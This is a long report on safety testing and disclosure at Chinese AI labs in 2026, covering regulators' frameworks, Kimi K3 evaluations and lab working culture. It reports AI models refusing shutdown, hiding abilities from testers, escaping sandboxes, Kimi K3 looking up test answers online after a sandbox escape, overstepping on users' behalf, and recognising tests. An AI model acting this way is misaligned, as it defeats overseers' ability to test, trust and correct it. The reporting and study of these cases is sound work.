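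The researchers also trained models to resist manipulation by other models, which reduced the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62% without harming their general abilities. They did not update the 2025 tests of biological and chemical knowledge, even though models had improved a great deal since then.

The laboratory's work shows that Chinese researchers know how to run this kind of test. According to AI Frontiers, the 2025 tests used evaluation software from Britain's AISI. But the laboratory selected models that were already available, and testing after release is too late for models with public weights.

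### Concordia AI and the state testers

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from many developers over time, which individual test reports cannot do. It covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and compares what models can do with how well their safeguards work.

The platform's results got worse during 2026. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. After launching a second version of the platform in July, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes in the platform, but the indices would also rise if models became more capable and their safeguards did not keep up.

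Concordia AI is independent of the developers, but not of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's approach, because it helped write the laboratory's framework. In July it published the 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China*, with a companion website for following policy, research and company practice.

CAICT, which also hosts the industry alliance, tests models for the state. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. Its first results of the year covered only agents on personal devices, and many of these agents had trouble refusing malicious tasks. CAICT has usually published such results without naming the models, so poor results cause companies little embarrassment.

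Official interest in loss of control is fairly new. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

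### TC260's third framework

TC260, the standards committee behind the chatbot tests, published the third version of its governance framework on September 14, 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance. The new version gives agents and robots their own risk categories, because mistakes by either can now cause damage beyond a chat conversation.

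TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes dangerous behaviour in more detail than one might expect from a Chinese standards document. It mentions models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also warns that users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and that its developer cannot then repair every copy. However, its list of risks is very broad and includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips.

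Under the framework, developers are supposed to:

- build safety into the design, development, release, operation and retirement of a product
- assess their own models, and accept checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators
- match their safeguards to the level of risk, judged by how people use the system, how capable it is and how widely it is used
- be able to detect a problem, find its cause and deal with it

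CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes most of these duties. The South Korean news site OhmyNews adds that each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person should approve its high-risk actions, and that the operator should cancel its credentials when the agent is retired.

Like the second version, the framework is not binding. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. A developer therefore has some reason to follow it, especially if it needs the same regulators' approval for a chatbot. But the testing needed to use the framework this way is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told the broadcaster that China still lacked regular specialist tests for polluted training data, hidden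 backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

Binding rules may follow the commitments. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that a policy issued in May by the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry already requires developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. In March TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a co-author of its test report. His role could bring the laboratory's methods into national standards.

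### Safety as compliance

Chinese labs are often criticized for treating safety as a matter of satisfying regulators. Lianhe Zaobao reports that most Chinese model developers have handled safety and alignment within their general compliance systems. This makes sense for the companies because failing a content test can keep a chatbot off the market, while until recently a developer lost nothing by not measuring its model's biological or hacking abilities.

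ByteDance's department is the clearest sign of change. People at Seed reportedly think that safety will decide whether companies can use models on a large scale, which gives ByteDance a commercial reason to work on it. A business will not let an agent that ignores instructions handle its payments or customer records. The department's remit also includes biological weapons, which commercial demand is less likely to explain, since customers rarely ask about them.

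The timing makes it hard to tell whether ByteDance acted from conviction or to satisfy regulators. A senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, warned on September 1 about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. TC260 published its framework two weeks later, and Seed's announcement followed in October. ByteDance may just have been preparing for the next rules. Even so, a company that prepares for rules about loss of control will do more useful work than one that prepares only for rules about content. A developer would show conviction more convincingly if it delayed a profitable model because of its own tests, when no regulator had asked it to.

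### Whether scarce chips limit testing

Chinese labs also argue that they have too little computing power to test their models thoroughly. A rough calculation suggests that this is a weak excuse for skipping the basic tests. Suppose DeepSeek gave V4 Pro 1,000 difficult tasks, let it try each one ten times, and allowed a million tokens per attempt. That comes to 10 billion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter and token, so the tests would need

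2 × 49 billion × 10 billion ≈ 10²¹ FLOP

or about 0.01% of the computing used to train the model. Running a model uses chips less efficiently than training does, and long texts add further work. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be only 1% of the training bill.

The argument is stronger for safety research. Testers have to train a model further to find out whether its safeguards can be removed, and researchers may have to repeat a training run with different rewards to study reward hacking. This work competes for chips with the next model and with paying customers, as ordinary research already did at Alibaba. Specialists who can design realistic tests of a model's biological or hacking skills are probably scarce too.

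Chip shortages therefore help explain why Chinese labs publish less safety research than the leading US labs, but not why the signatories lack thresholds, because a company doesn't need chips to write down what it would refuse to release.

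## Kimi K3 and what developers disclose about risk

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights 11 days later. The company explained in detail how it had built the model but wrote very little about the harm the model could do. Most of the public evidence on that comes from government testers, security companies and independent researchers.

### Moonshot's account of K3

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that can handle a million tokens of text at once. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* notes that Moonshot had not yet disclosed the number of parameters used per token, the training data and methods, or the licence. A 47-page technical report later that month provided many of these details. K3 uses 104.2 billion parameters per token, more than twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to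 genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

Much of the report concerns the computation needed to read long texts. An ordinary attention layer compares every word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text quadruples the work. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles their work. The summary loses detail, so every fourth layer uses ordinary attention. K3 also has 896 expert subnetworks and uses 16 of them per token. Moonshot estimates that K3's design and training methods together produce about 2.5 times as much improvement from the same computing power as Kimi K2's did.

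To teach K3 to work on its own, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can practise or take tests. It also trained nine teacher models, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained K3 to combine their skills.

The launch post has 35 rows of test scores on coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but none measures whether K3 could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a network. Moonshot lists three limitations, one of which, "excessive proactiveness", relates to safety. Because K3's training emphasised long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it encounters a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot doesn't say how often this happens, but it advises customers who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions.

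### Tests by the British and US governments

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on July 23, four days before the weights came out, and updated it on August 12. They used two tests.

ExploitBench consists of 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The testers give the model a known flaw and measure how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. K3 did not achieve this in any task, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 of the 41 on average.

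The second test was the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had also used to estimate the open-weight lag. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models succeeded in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The one success does show that K3 can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without help once it has a way in.

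K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. So although K3 is less skilled than the best US models, it is probably easier to misuse.

The assessment is preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. They did not report on biological or chemical risks.

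The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak results. This is plausible because US companies block many hacking requests, so training on their models' answers would provide few good examples. But K3 also trails the US models in several ordinary tests, so it may simply be a somewhat weaker model.

Irregular, a private evaluator, ran K3 on its own machines for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and found it strong on short, well-defined hacking tasks. AISI had found the same strength in GLM-5.2. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes AISI's warning that defenders have a "short window" before today's best hacking skills become available without the same safeguards. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the warning is AISI's own.

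### The reported escape from a sandbox

On August 7, 2026, news outlets reported that K3 had escaped a sandbox while Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity start-up, was testing the model's defensive skills. Several reports describe the sandbox as the British government's, but Business Standard's more detailed *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* says that Frontier Security ran the test itself with software from AISI.

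The sandbox had a configuration error that let K3 reach the internet, where it found the answers to the test and used them. It did not break into anyone else's systems. Frontier Security called this behaviour specification gaming, which is much the same as the reward hacking DeepSeek has studied. The behaviour also fits Moonshot's warning that K3 oversteps. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), notes that the escape could plausibly have led to harm but that no one reported any.

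Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argues in The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* that K3 lacks guardrails and that this makes it "a very good hacking model". The government tests support the claim about guardrails much better than the claim about hacking. Looking up answers takes little hacking skill, and the press accounts omit how many times Frontier Security ran the test and how often K3 cheated. Moonshot did not immediately comment.

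Models from the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently left their test environments, and some did worse than K3 by going on to attack outside organisations. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* points out that those incidents involved unreleased models or models with deliberately lowered safeguards, whereas K3 was the version anyone could download.

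### Later models with weaker hacking skills

Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026. They give no before-and-after scores, so the size of the reduction is unclear. Tencent also reduced the offensive cyber skills of its Hy4 model. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level where they could do real harm. In October, the security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

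A developer can weaken a model's skill by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. This suits open-weight models because a user can switch off a filter or train away a refusal, but has to teach the model any knowledge it never acquired. The best evidence comes from biology. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI and AISI removed dangerous biological material from the training data of fairly small models and found that the missing knowledge was hard to teach through further training. However, the models could still use such material if it was in the prompt.

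Hacking skill is probably harder to remove from a model than biological knowledge, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding and understanding it first. Ding and Anderson report that the recent Chinese models became better at defence while their offensive skills fell, but independent tests would be needed to confirm that the two can be separated so neatly. Xiaojian Li, founder of Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material was a good compromise between cost and effect but could not eliminate the risk.

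Zhipu changed the order of its GLM-5.3 release, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August. This gave the organisations time to make repairs. Zhipu also decided to reserve the most sensitive cyber abilities for vetted researchers, but because the weights are public, this restriction works only if the downloadable version lacks those abilities.

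K3 also came out in two stages, with online access first and the weights later. But Moonshot said the 11-day delay was to work out technical details with hosting companies and open-source software maintainers. It did not promise to use that time for risk tests or to hold back the weights if outsiders found a problem.

October's draft export rules may well have influenced K3.1 Pro and Hy4, but Zhipu had staged its release two months earlier. Zhipu may have anticipated limits, which officials had been discussing with companies since June, or it may have wanted to avoid blame for an attack.

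### Technical reports and system cards

In technical reports, Chinese developers mostly tell other engineers how they built a model, while US developers mostly use system cards to tell the public which dangers they looked for. The table compares four Chinese documents with the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their main models. The Qwen and GLM reports are from 2025, so they may not reflect what Alibaba and Zhipu do now.

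| Item | DeepSeek-R1 (*Nature* version) | Qwen3 | GLM-4.5 | Kimi K3 | US system cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Detailed, with the V3 report | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Mostly withheld |
| Training data | Broad description; 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 | Broad description; 36 trillion tokens | Broad description; 23 trillion tokens | Dataset not public | Broad description |
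| Compute | GPU-hours and cost | No total | No total | Efficiency relative to K2 | Withheld |
| Capability tests | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive |
| Dangerous-capability tests | None published | None | None | None in the launch post | Biology, chemistry, cyber, AI research |
| Safeguards | External filter, tested | Hardly discussed | Test of safety knowledge | Advice to customers | Refusals, filters, monitoring |
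| Outside review | Journal referees | None reported | None reported | None reported at launch | Often government or private testers |

Moonshot's previous report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), has much the same focus as the company's K3 documents. It covers evaluation results and training methods, including a way of teaching a model text and images together from early in training.

The US companies disclose less of what would help a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the number of parameters in their flagship models, so outsiders have to guess how much computing was used to train them. An engineer can learn more from Moonshot's 47-page report than from a much longer US system card.

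But US cards sometimes let readers follow a decision about risk. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make biological or chemical weapons, and released it with stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic published both the tests and the decision, so readers could disagree with either. None of the four Chinese documents in the table connects a test result to a decision to release a model. The US record is uneven too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro for public use in March 2025 and published its model card only weeks later.

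### DeepSeek's safety tests in *Nature*

DeepSeek has published the most detailed safety tests of the four developers. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, eight months after the model's release. The referees had asked for more information about safety, and DeepSeek added a long section to the supplementary material.

It tested R1 in two forms. One was the model alone. The other had the external filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service, which works in two steps:

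1. The system compares each conversation with a list of risky keywords.
2. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether the service should withdraw the answer.

DeepSeek first ran six public safety tests and compared R1 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. R1 did about as well as the others on most tests. Its weakest result without the filter was on HarmBench. DeepSeek attributed this mainly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

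The company then wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of harm. Roughly a quarter of R1's answers were unsafe without the filter, and fewer than a tenth were unsafe with it. In a further test across 50 languages, R1's safety score was 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3%, and GPT-4o scored 75.2%.

The filter made the most difference when DeepSeek combined its questions with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Most of R1's answers to these were unsafe without the filter, compared with only a few percent with it. DeepSeek concluded that R1's safety was moderate without the filter, similar to GPT-4o's, and superior with it.

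People who download R1 get the model without DeepSeek's filter, so the worse set of results applies to them. DeepSeek admitted this and advised anyone building a service on R1 to add similar controls. It also warned that better reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable, and that further training could remove the model's protections. DeepSeek was frank about its best-known product, but it made these admissions long after developers around the world had copied the weights.

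The tests measure whether R1 gives harmful answers, but not how much those answers would help someone build a weapon, which most US tests of biological risk try to measure. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and cyberattacks. DeepSeek has never published the results. If the report is right, the company had at least some ability to run such tests and chose not to disclose what it found.

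### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it used public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Independent experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

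| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Zhipu | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.98 |

An A is worth 4 points on this scale. The three Chinese companies scored about as well as xAI and Meta, so the widest gap is between the top three US companies and everyone else. Small differences, such as the 0.02 points between Zhipu and Meta, mean little because the scores come from a few experts' judgments. Zhipu and DeepSeek had both received an F in the summer of 2025.

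The experts could only grade what they knew about, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but tells nobody will do badly. The institute cautioned in the summer edition that it is less customary for Chinese companies to publish safety information, and that China relies more on regulation and less on companies' own rules. The index is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of how dangerous their models are. The December grades predate Kimi K3 and the staged releases of 2026, and the institute did not grade Moonshot.

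### Replies to the charge of silence

Defenders of the Chinese companies point out that anyone can test an open-weight model, and K3 partly supports their argument. Irregular tested its own copy of the model within weeks, and Anzen Research, a one-person project, published an audit on August 10 with all its logs and settings. The audit found that K3 almost always recognised when it was taking a test, and that its rates of misaligned and persuasive behaviour varied several-fold with the configuration. Some of the recorded refusals came from the hosting company's filters rather than from K3. Outsiders can check such findings on a downloaded model, but not on a closed one whose owner may change it at any time.

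Still, few people can run K3 themselves, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely connected AI chips. Outsiders also lack the training data and earlier versions of the model, which the developer can examine when something goes wrong. Above all, they usually begin testing only after the weights are published. The government assessment of K3 was an exception, because Moonshot offered online access before it published the weights.

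The second reply, that developers report to regulators in private, is true, but the file required to register a chatbot need not cover hacking or biology. Companies may tell officials more than the rules require, though outsiders cannot check this. A foreign hospital or bank that runs the weights also gets no benefit from a file in Beijing.

Publishing also carries political risks, which are harder to dismiss. A Chinese company that announced that its model could break into networks would give US officials a reason to restrict it and might attract export controls at home. US officials already accuse Moonshot of using banned chips and distillation. According to Business Standard, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider restrictions on open models built by unauthorised distillation. Local officials, meanwhile, like to celebrate launches. The Beijing Municipal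 Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promoted K3 and repeated Moonshot's efficiency claim.

These risks would explain why a company withholds a particular result, but they are a weaker reason for publishing nothing. DeepSeek described in a leading journal how badly R1 did without its filter, and no public penalty followed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which depends on government support, publishes frontier-risk results for named Chinese models. A developer could also describe which dangers it tests for and who decides on a release without revealing how well its model can attack a network.

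## Working life inside Chinese labs compared with Western ones

Most of what is publicly known about working life in Chinese labs comes from founders, recruiters and a few employees. DeepSeek is the best documented lab. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave long interviews in May 2023 and July 2024, and a recording of a four-hour talk he gave to investors in May 2026 was leaked. He had an interest in promoting the company on all three occasions. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which translates part of the talk, notes that he has not confirmed the recording. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says he was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round, which suggests that the recording is genuine.

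| Practice | DeepSeek | ByteDance and Alibaba | Leading US labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Mostly new graduates until 2025 | Graduates and senior people from competitors | Graduates and senior people from competitors |
| Projects | Up to half assigned, the rest free | Closely tied to products | Increasingly tied to products |
| Chips for research | Easy access for small trials | Research competes with customers | Research competes with customers |
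| Hours | Most staff leave by 7 p.m. | Reportedly 70 to 80 a week at ByteDance | Reportedly 70 to 80 a week at several |
| Publication | Weights and detailed methods | Mixed, with most flagships closed | Little about flagship models |
| Public dissent | Personal posts | Complaints about managers | Open letters, some with executives' support |

### New graduates and experienced hires

In the first interview, Liang said that ability, creativity and love of the work mattered more in the long run than experience. He reasoned that an experienced person says at once how to do a task, while a newcomer keeps trying until they find a solution that fits the situation (于, 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*). In the second interview, a year later, he described the team behind DeepSeek-V2 as mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university, and said that none had returned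 from abroad (ChinaTalk translation).

LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an unsigned summary of a Chinese press article, reports that of 172 researchers who worked on three generations of models, more than 70% were under 30 and more than 70% had only a bachelor's or master's degree.

DeepSeek has since begun to recruit more like its competitors. In May 2026 it hired a former engineer from the trading firm Jane Street to work on software that turns a model into an agent (Chow, 2026, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*). A month later it wanted to at least double every department, according to *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'* (Hale, 2026). LabIndex reports that the research team has just over 100 people and only two levels, Liang and everyone else, and that Liang attends every team's meetings. Growth may strain this way of working, since he could hardly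 attend them all with several times as many teams.

### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

Two studies from Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of people named on DeepSeek's papers. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* covered 223 authors of five papers in April 2025. An update (Hoover Institution, 2026) covered 356 authors of seven papers, up to DeepSeek-V4.

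The researchers found past employers or universities for 271 of the 356. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had worked or studied in the United States. This is good evidence that China can train frontier researchers without sending them abroad, and it broadly supports what Liang said in 2024. But only ten of the 31 "key team" members, who appear on all seven papers, had purely Chinese careers, so foreign experience seems more common among the company's core researchers than among the rest.

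Johnston and Zegart also dispute the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced people, pointing out that its key team members averaged more than 1,500 citations. This doesn't contradict LabIndex's figures, because a researcher can be both young and widely cited. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* reports that DeepSeek's core team was evenly strong, whereas OpenAI had a few researchers with exceptionally high citation counts.

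The studies' conclusion about people returning from the United States is weaker. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, which the Hoover Institution treats as a sign that the US fails to keep the researchers it trains. But everyone in the sample had contributed to DeepSeek's papers. Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States and never worked with DeepSeek are missing, so the figure doesn't measure what share return home.

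### Choosing projects and getting chips

Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek let researchers come up with their own projects and assigned people and chips once an idea looked promising. The compressed attention memory in DeepSeek's models, for example, began when a young researcher thought of an alternative to the usual design, and a team spent months making it work. In 2026 Liang told investors that assigned work should take no more than half of an employee's time.

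He also told them that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data (preparing and marking examples for training) because good examples were expensive. This may just be their assigned work, but it makes the job sound less romantic than it does in the interviews.

Access to chips may have tightened as well. In 2024 anyone on DeepSeek's team could use the training cluster without approval. A speaker in a ChinaTalk discussion thought this gave the company an advantage, because waiting two weeks for chips to test a hunch stops progress. By 2026 researchers could pursue their own ideas as long as computing power was available. Liang argued that such work needs very few chips. That is plausible for a first trial, but not for testing whether an idea works in a flagship model.

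Larger companies in both China and the United States have more trouble protecting research. Qwen's researchers had to compete with Alibaba's customers for chips. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team studying how to control superhuman AI, but Fortune reported a year later that the team never got it.

ByteDance put paid services ahead of its science team, according to a commentary in OhmyNews. The team's head, Gu Quanquan, left in June 2026, although his group had built a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules and reportedly beat Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, complained of losing control to Google, and ChinaTalk reports that he resigned in August 2026. Company size and commercial pressure explain these cases better than whether the company is Chinese or Western.

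### Hours

China's best-known work schedule is "996", from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours in total. Chinese law normally limits overtime to 36 hours a month, which someone on this schedule would exceed in the second week. The Supreme People's Court confirmed in 2021 that the schedule is illegal, but it is still in use.

DeepSeek is an exception to the long working hours. "We generally don't work overtime," Liang said in the leaked talk, as quoted by Royle (2026) in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*. He explained that people can't do research under too much pressure and that DeepSeek takes on few projects. LabIndex adds that most employees leave between 6 and 7 p.m., that nobody records attendance, and that Liang thinks tired people make bad decisions that waste scarce chips.

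LabIndex also puts the working week at Google, OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance at 70 to 80 hours. If that is roughly right, engineers at the three US companies work as long as those at ByteDance and much longer than those at DeepSeek. But the summary cites no survey or other basis for the figure, which can hardly apply to everyone at four such different companies. Royle quotes venture investors who want Western start-ups to adopt 996, but this shows what investors admire and is weak evidence of the hours people work. The available reports don't support the general claim that Chinese labs work longer, and nobody has published comparable data that could settle the question.

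### Pay and movement between companies

ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left large Chinese internet companies in a year, and that annual pay for the most sought-after specialists reached 20 million yuan. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed group, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Those departures are equal to only about 7% of Seed's current research and engineering staff, though some of them led teams.

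A headhunter told 徐 (2026, *AI人才3次大迁徙*) that recruiters first targeted Baidu's Ernie team, then the best-known start-ups, then Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those who have left DeepSeek include Wei Haoran, who worked on its text-recognition models, and Ruan Chong, who joined a self-driving company. According to LabIndex, no group departed as a whole.

The largest reported offers are hard to verify. When Guo Daya reportedly moved from DeepSeek to ByteDance, press reports put his pay at up to 100 million yuan a year. A ByteDance executive denied the figure, according to the Russian site Ferra, which cites the South China Morning Post. He said Seed pays in cash, ByteDance shares and options tied to Doubao, and that staff could in theory make hundreds of millions of yuan by exercising the options after four years. US offers have probably gone higher. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025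 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account.

Researchers also move between countries. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reports that Tian Yonglong, who had worked at Google and OpenAI, joined Tencent in mid-2026 to lead work on models that handle text, images and sound. Pang Tianyu came from a Singapore laboratory and reportedly left Tencent within nine months. Other researchers leave to start companies, as many in the US have done. OhmyNews reports that Lin Junyang, formerly of Qwen, sought funding at a valuation of about $2 billion before his company had a name or a product.

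### Copying and sharing

In 2024 Liang himself accused Chinese companies of copying, saying that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation. His interviewer noted that most Chinese companies took their model designs directly from Meta's Llama. DeepSeek's own record since then is mixed. R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by four months, but DeepSeek published a training method that others could study. It has also tried unusual ideas, such as converting text into images before a model reads it. The charge of copying also doesn't fit Moonshot's attention design for Kimi K3.

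The technical reports of DeepSeek and Moonshot support the belief that Chinese labs share more than Western ones, at least about engineering. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some AI papers by six months to protect its lead. But the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes training data and code that most Chinese companies withhold. Only five of ten leading Chinese companies reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to a Concordia AI count reported in NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

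Publishing exposes a lab to poaching, because recruiters can use author lists to find its researchers. Liang plays down the role of individual researchers and describes DeepSeek as a team of ordinary people.

### General intelligence as the ability to work

People at Chinese labs usually define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", as Graylin and colleagues found in Shanghai. They treat AGI as one long-term goal among several and don't picture a conscious or godlike machine. Graylin thinks Americans frame AGI differently and that this may cause misunderstandings. But since 2018 OpenAI's charter has defined AGI much as people at Chinese labs do, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

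Liang takes AGI more seriously than most of his Chinese competitors seem to. In 2024 he expected it within two, five or ten years, and in any case within his lifetime. In 2026 he told investors that it would not arrive at a single moment, but that progress could accelerate as AI helped with AI research. DeepSeek's next model was therefore meant first to help its own staff build the one after it. He thought the main unsolved problem was continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training.

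Many US researchers consider this kind of feedback dangerous because models could improve faster than people learn to control them. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour talk. He was speaking at a fundraising meeting, where founders are less likely to voice doubts, but he also described AGI mainly as a scientific puzzle in earlier interviews.

### Whether fear of catastrophe guides careers

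In the United States, beliefs about catastrophic risk have influenced where some researchers work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and others later followed them. No leading Chinese developer began this way. Liang said he hired for passion and curiosity, and Graylin and colleagues found that loss of control was largely absent from labs' priorities. ByteDance's new safety department may attract people with other motives. Nobody has published a survey of Chinese lab staff on this question, so the evidence is limited to a few founders' statements and conversations at one conference.

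Two DeepSeek researchers have expressed concern about AI from inside the labs. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reports that one of them, Chen Deli, voiced concern about AI's effects on society while representing the company at the state-backed World Internet Conference in November 2025. Reuters quoted him as saying that AI could take over the rest of human work within 10 to 20 years.

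In September 2026 his colleague Liu Shengyu wrote a personal post that spread widely online. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips, and expected AI to match him within a year. He kept working because he thought other companies would end his career even if he stopped. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He most feared that a few companies would control the best AI, and he named Anthropic as the one he trusted least. He saw this as a reason to build strong open models faster.

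### Open letters and resignation essays

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* names only American and European employers. The letter had some support from management, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's head of research also signed it, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

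US lab employees can lose their jobs over sharing information with outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety evaluator without following company procedures. The researchers responded with an open letter, according to 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026).

No comparable letter on AI risk from staff at Chinese labs was publicly known by early December 2026, although a small or quickly deleted one could have gone unnoticed. 智通财经's *逾1100名AI从业者联名请愿 呼吁美国支持放缓前沿AI研发步伐* (2026) reported the US letter openly within a day, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the absence. Several prominent Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have signed international statements on AI risk.

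Chinese technology workers protest about their working conditions. In 2019 thousands supported an online campaign against 996 on the US-owned site GitHub, and several Chinese browsers then blocked the page. In June 2026 a former product manager at DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, published a 75,000-character essay about overtime and chaotic management that named the unit's chief 73 times. Alibaba's partners criticised DingTalk's management on the company's internal network, and the chief lost his post, according to TMTPost. The episode makes it hard to call the workforce simply obedient, though the former manager had already resigned and had the support of senior management.

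A joint letter on slowing AI would be riskier in China, which has no independent trade unions and where the authorities are wary of anyone who organises people across companies. Signatories would be asking to slow a technology that the state wants to advance, at a time when Chinese media dismiss US warnings as "fear marketing". They could also lose unvested options or face travel restrictions. Many may be bound by non-compete agreements, which Chinese law allows for up to two years after they leave and California largely bans. Liu cut short a remark about communism in his post because he worried that censors would block it.

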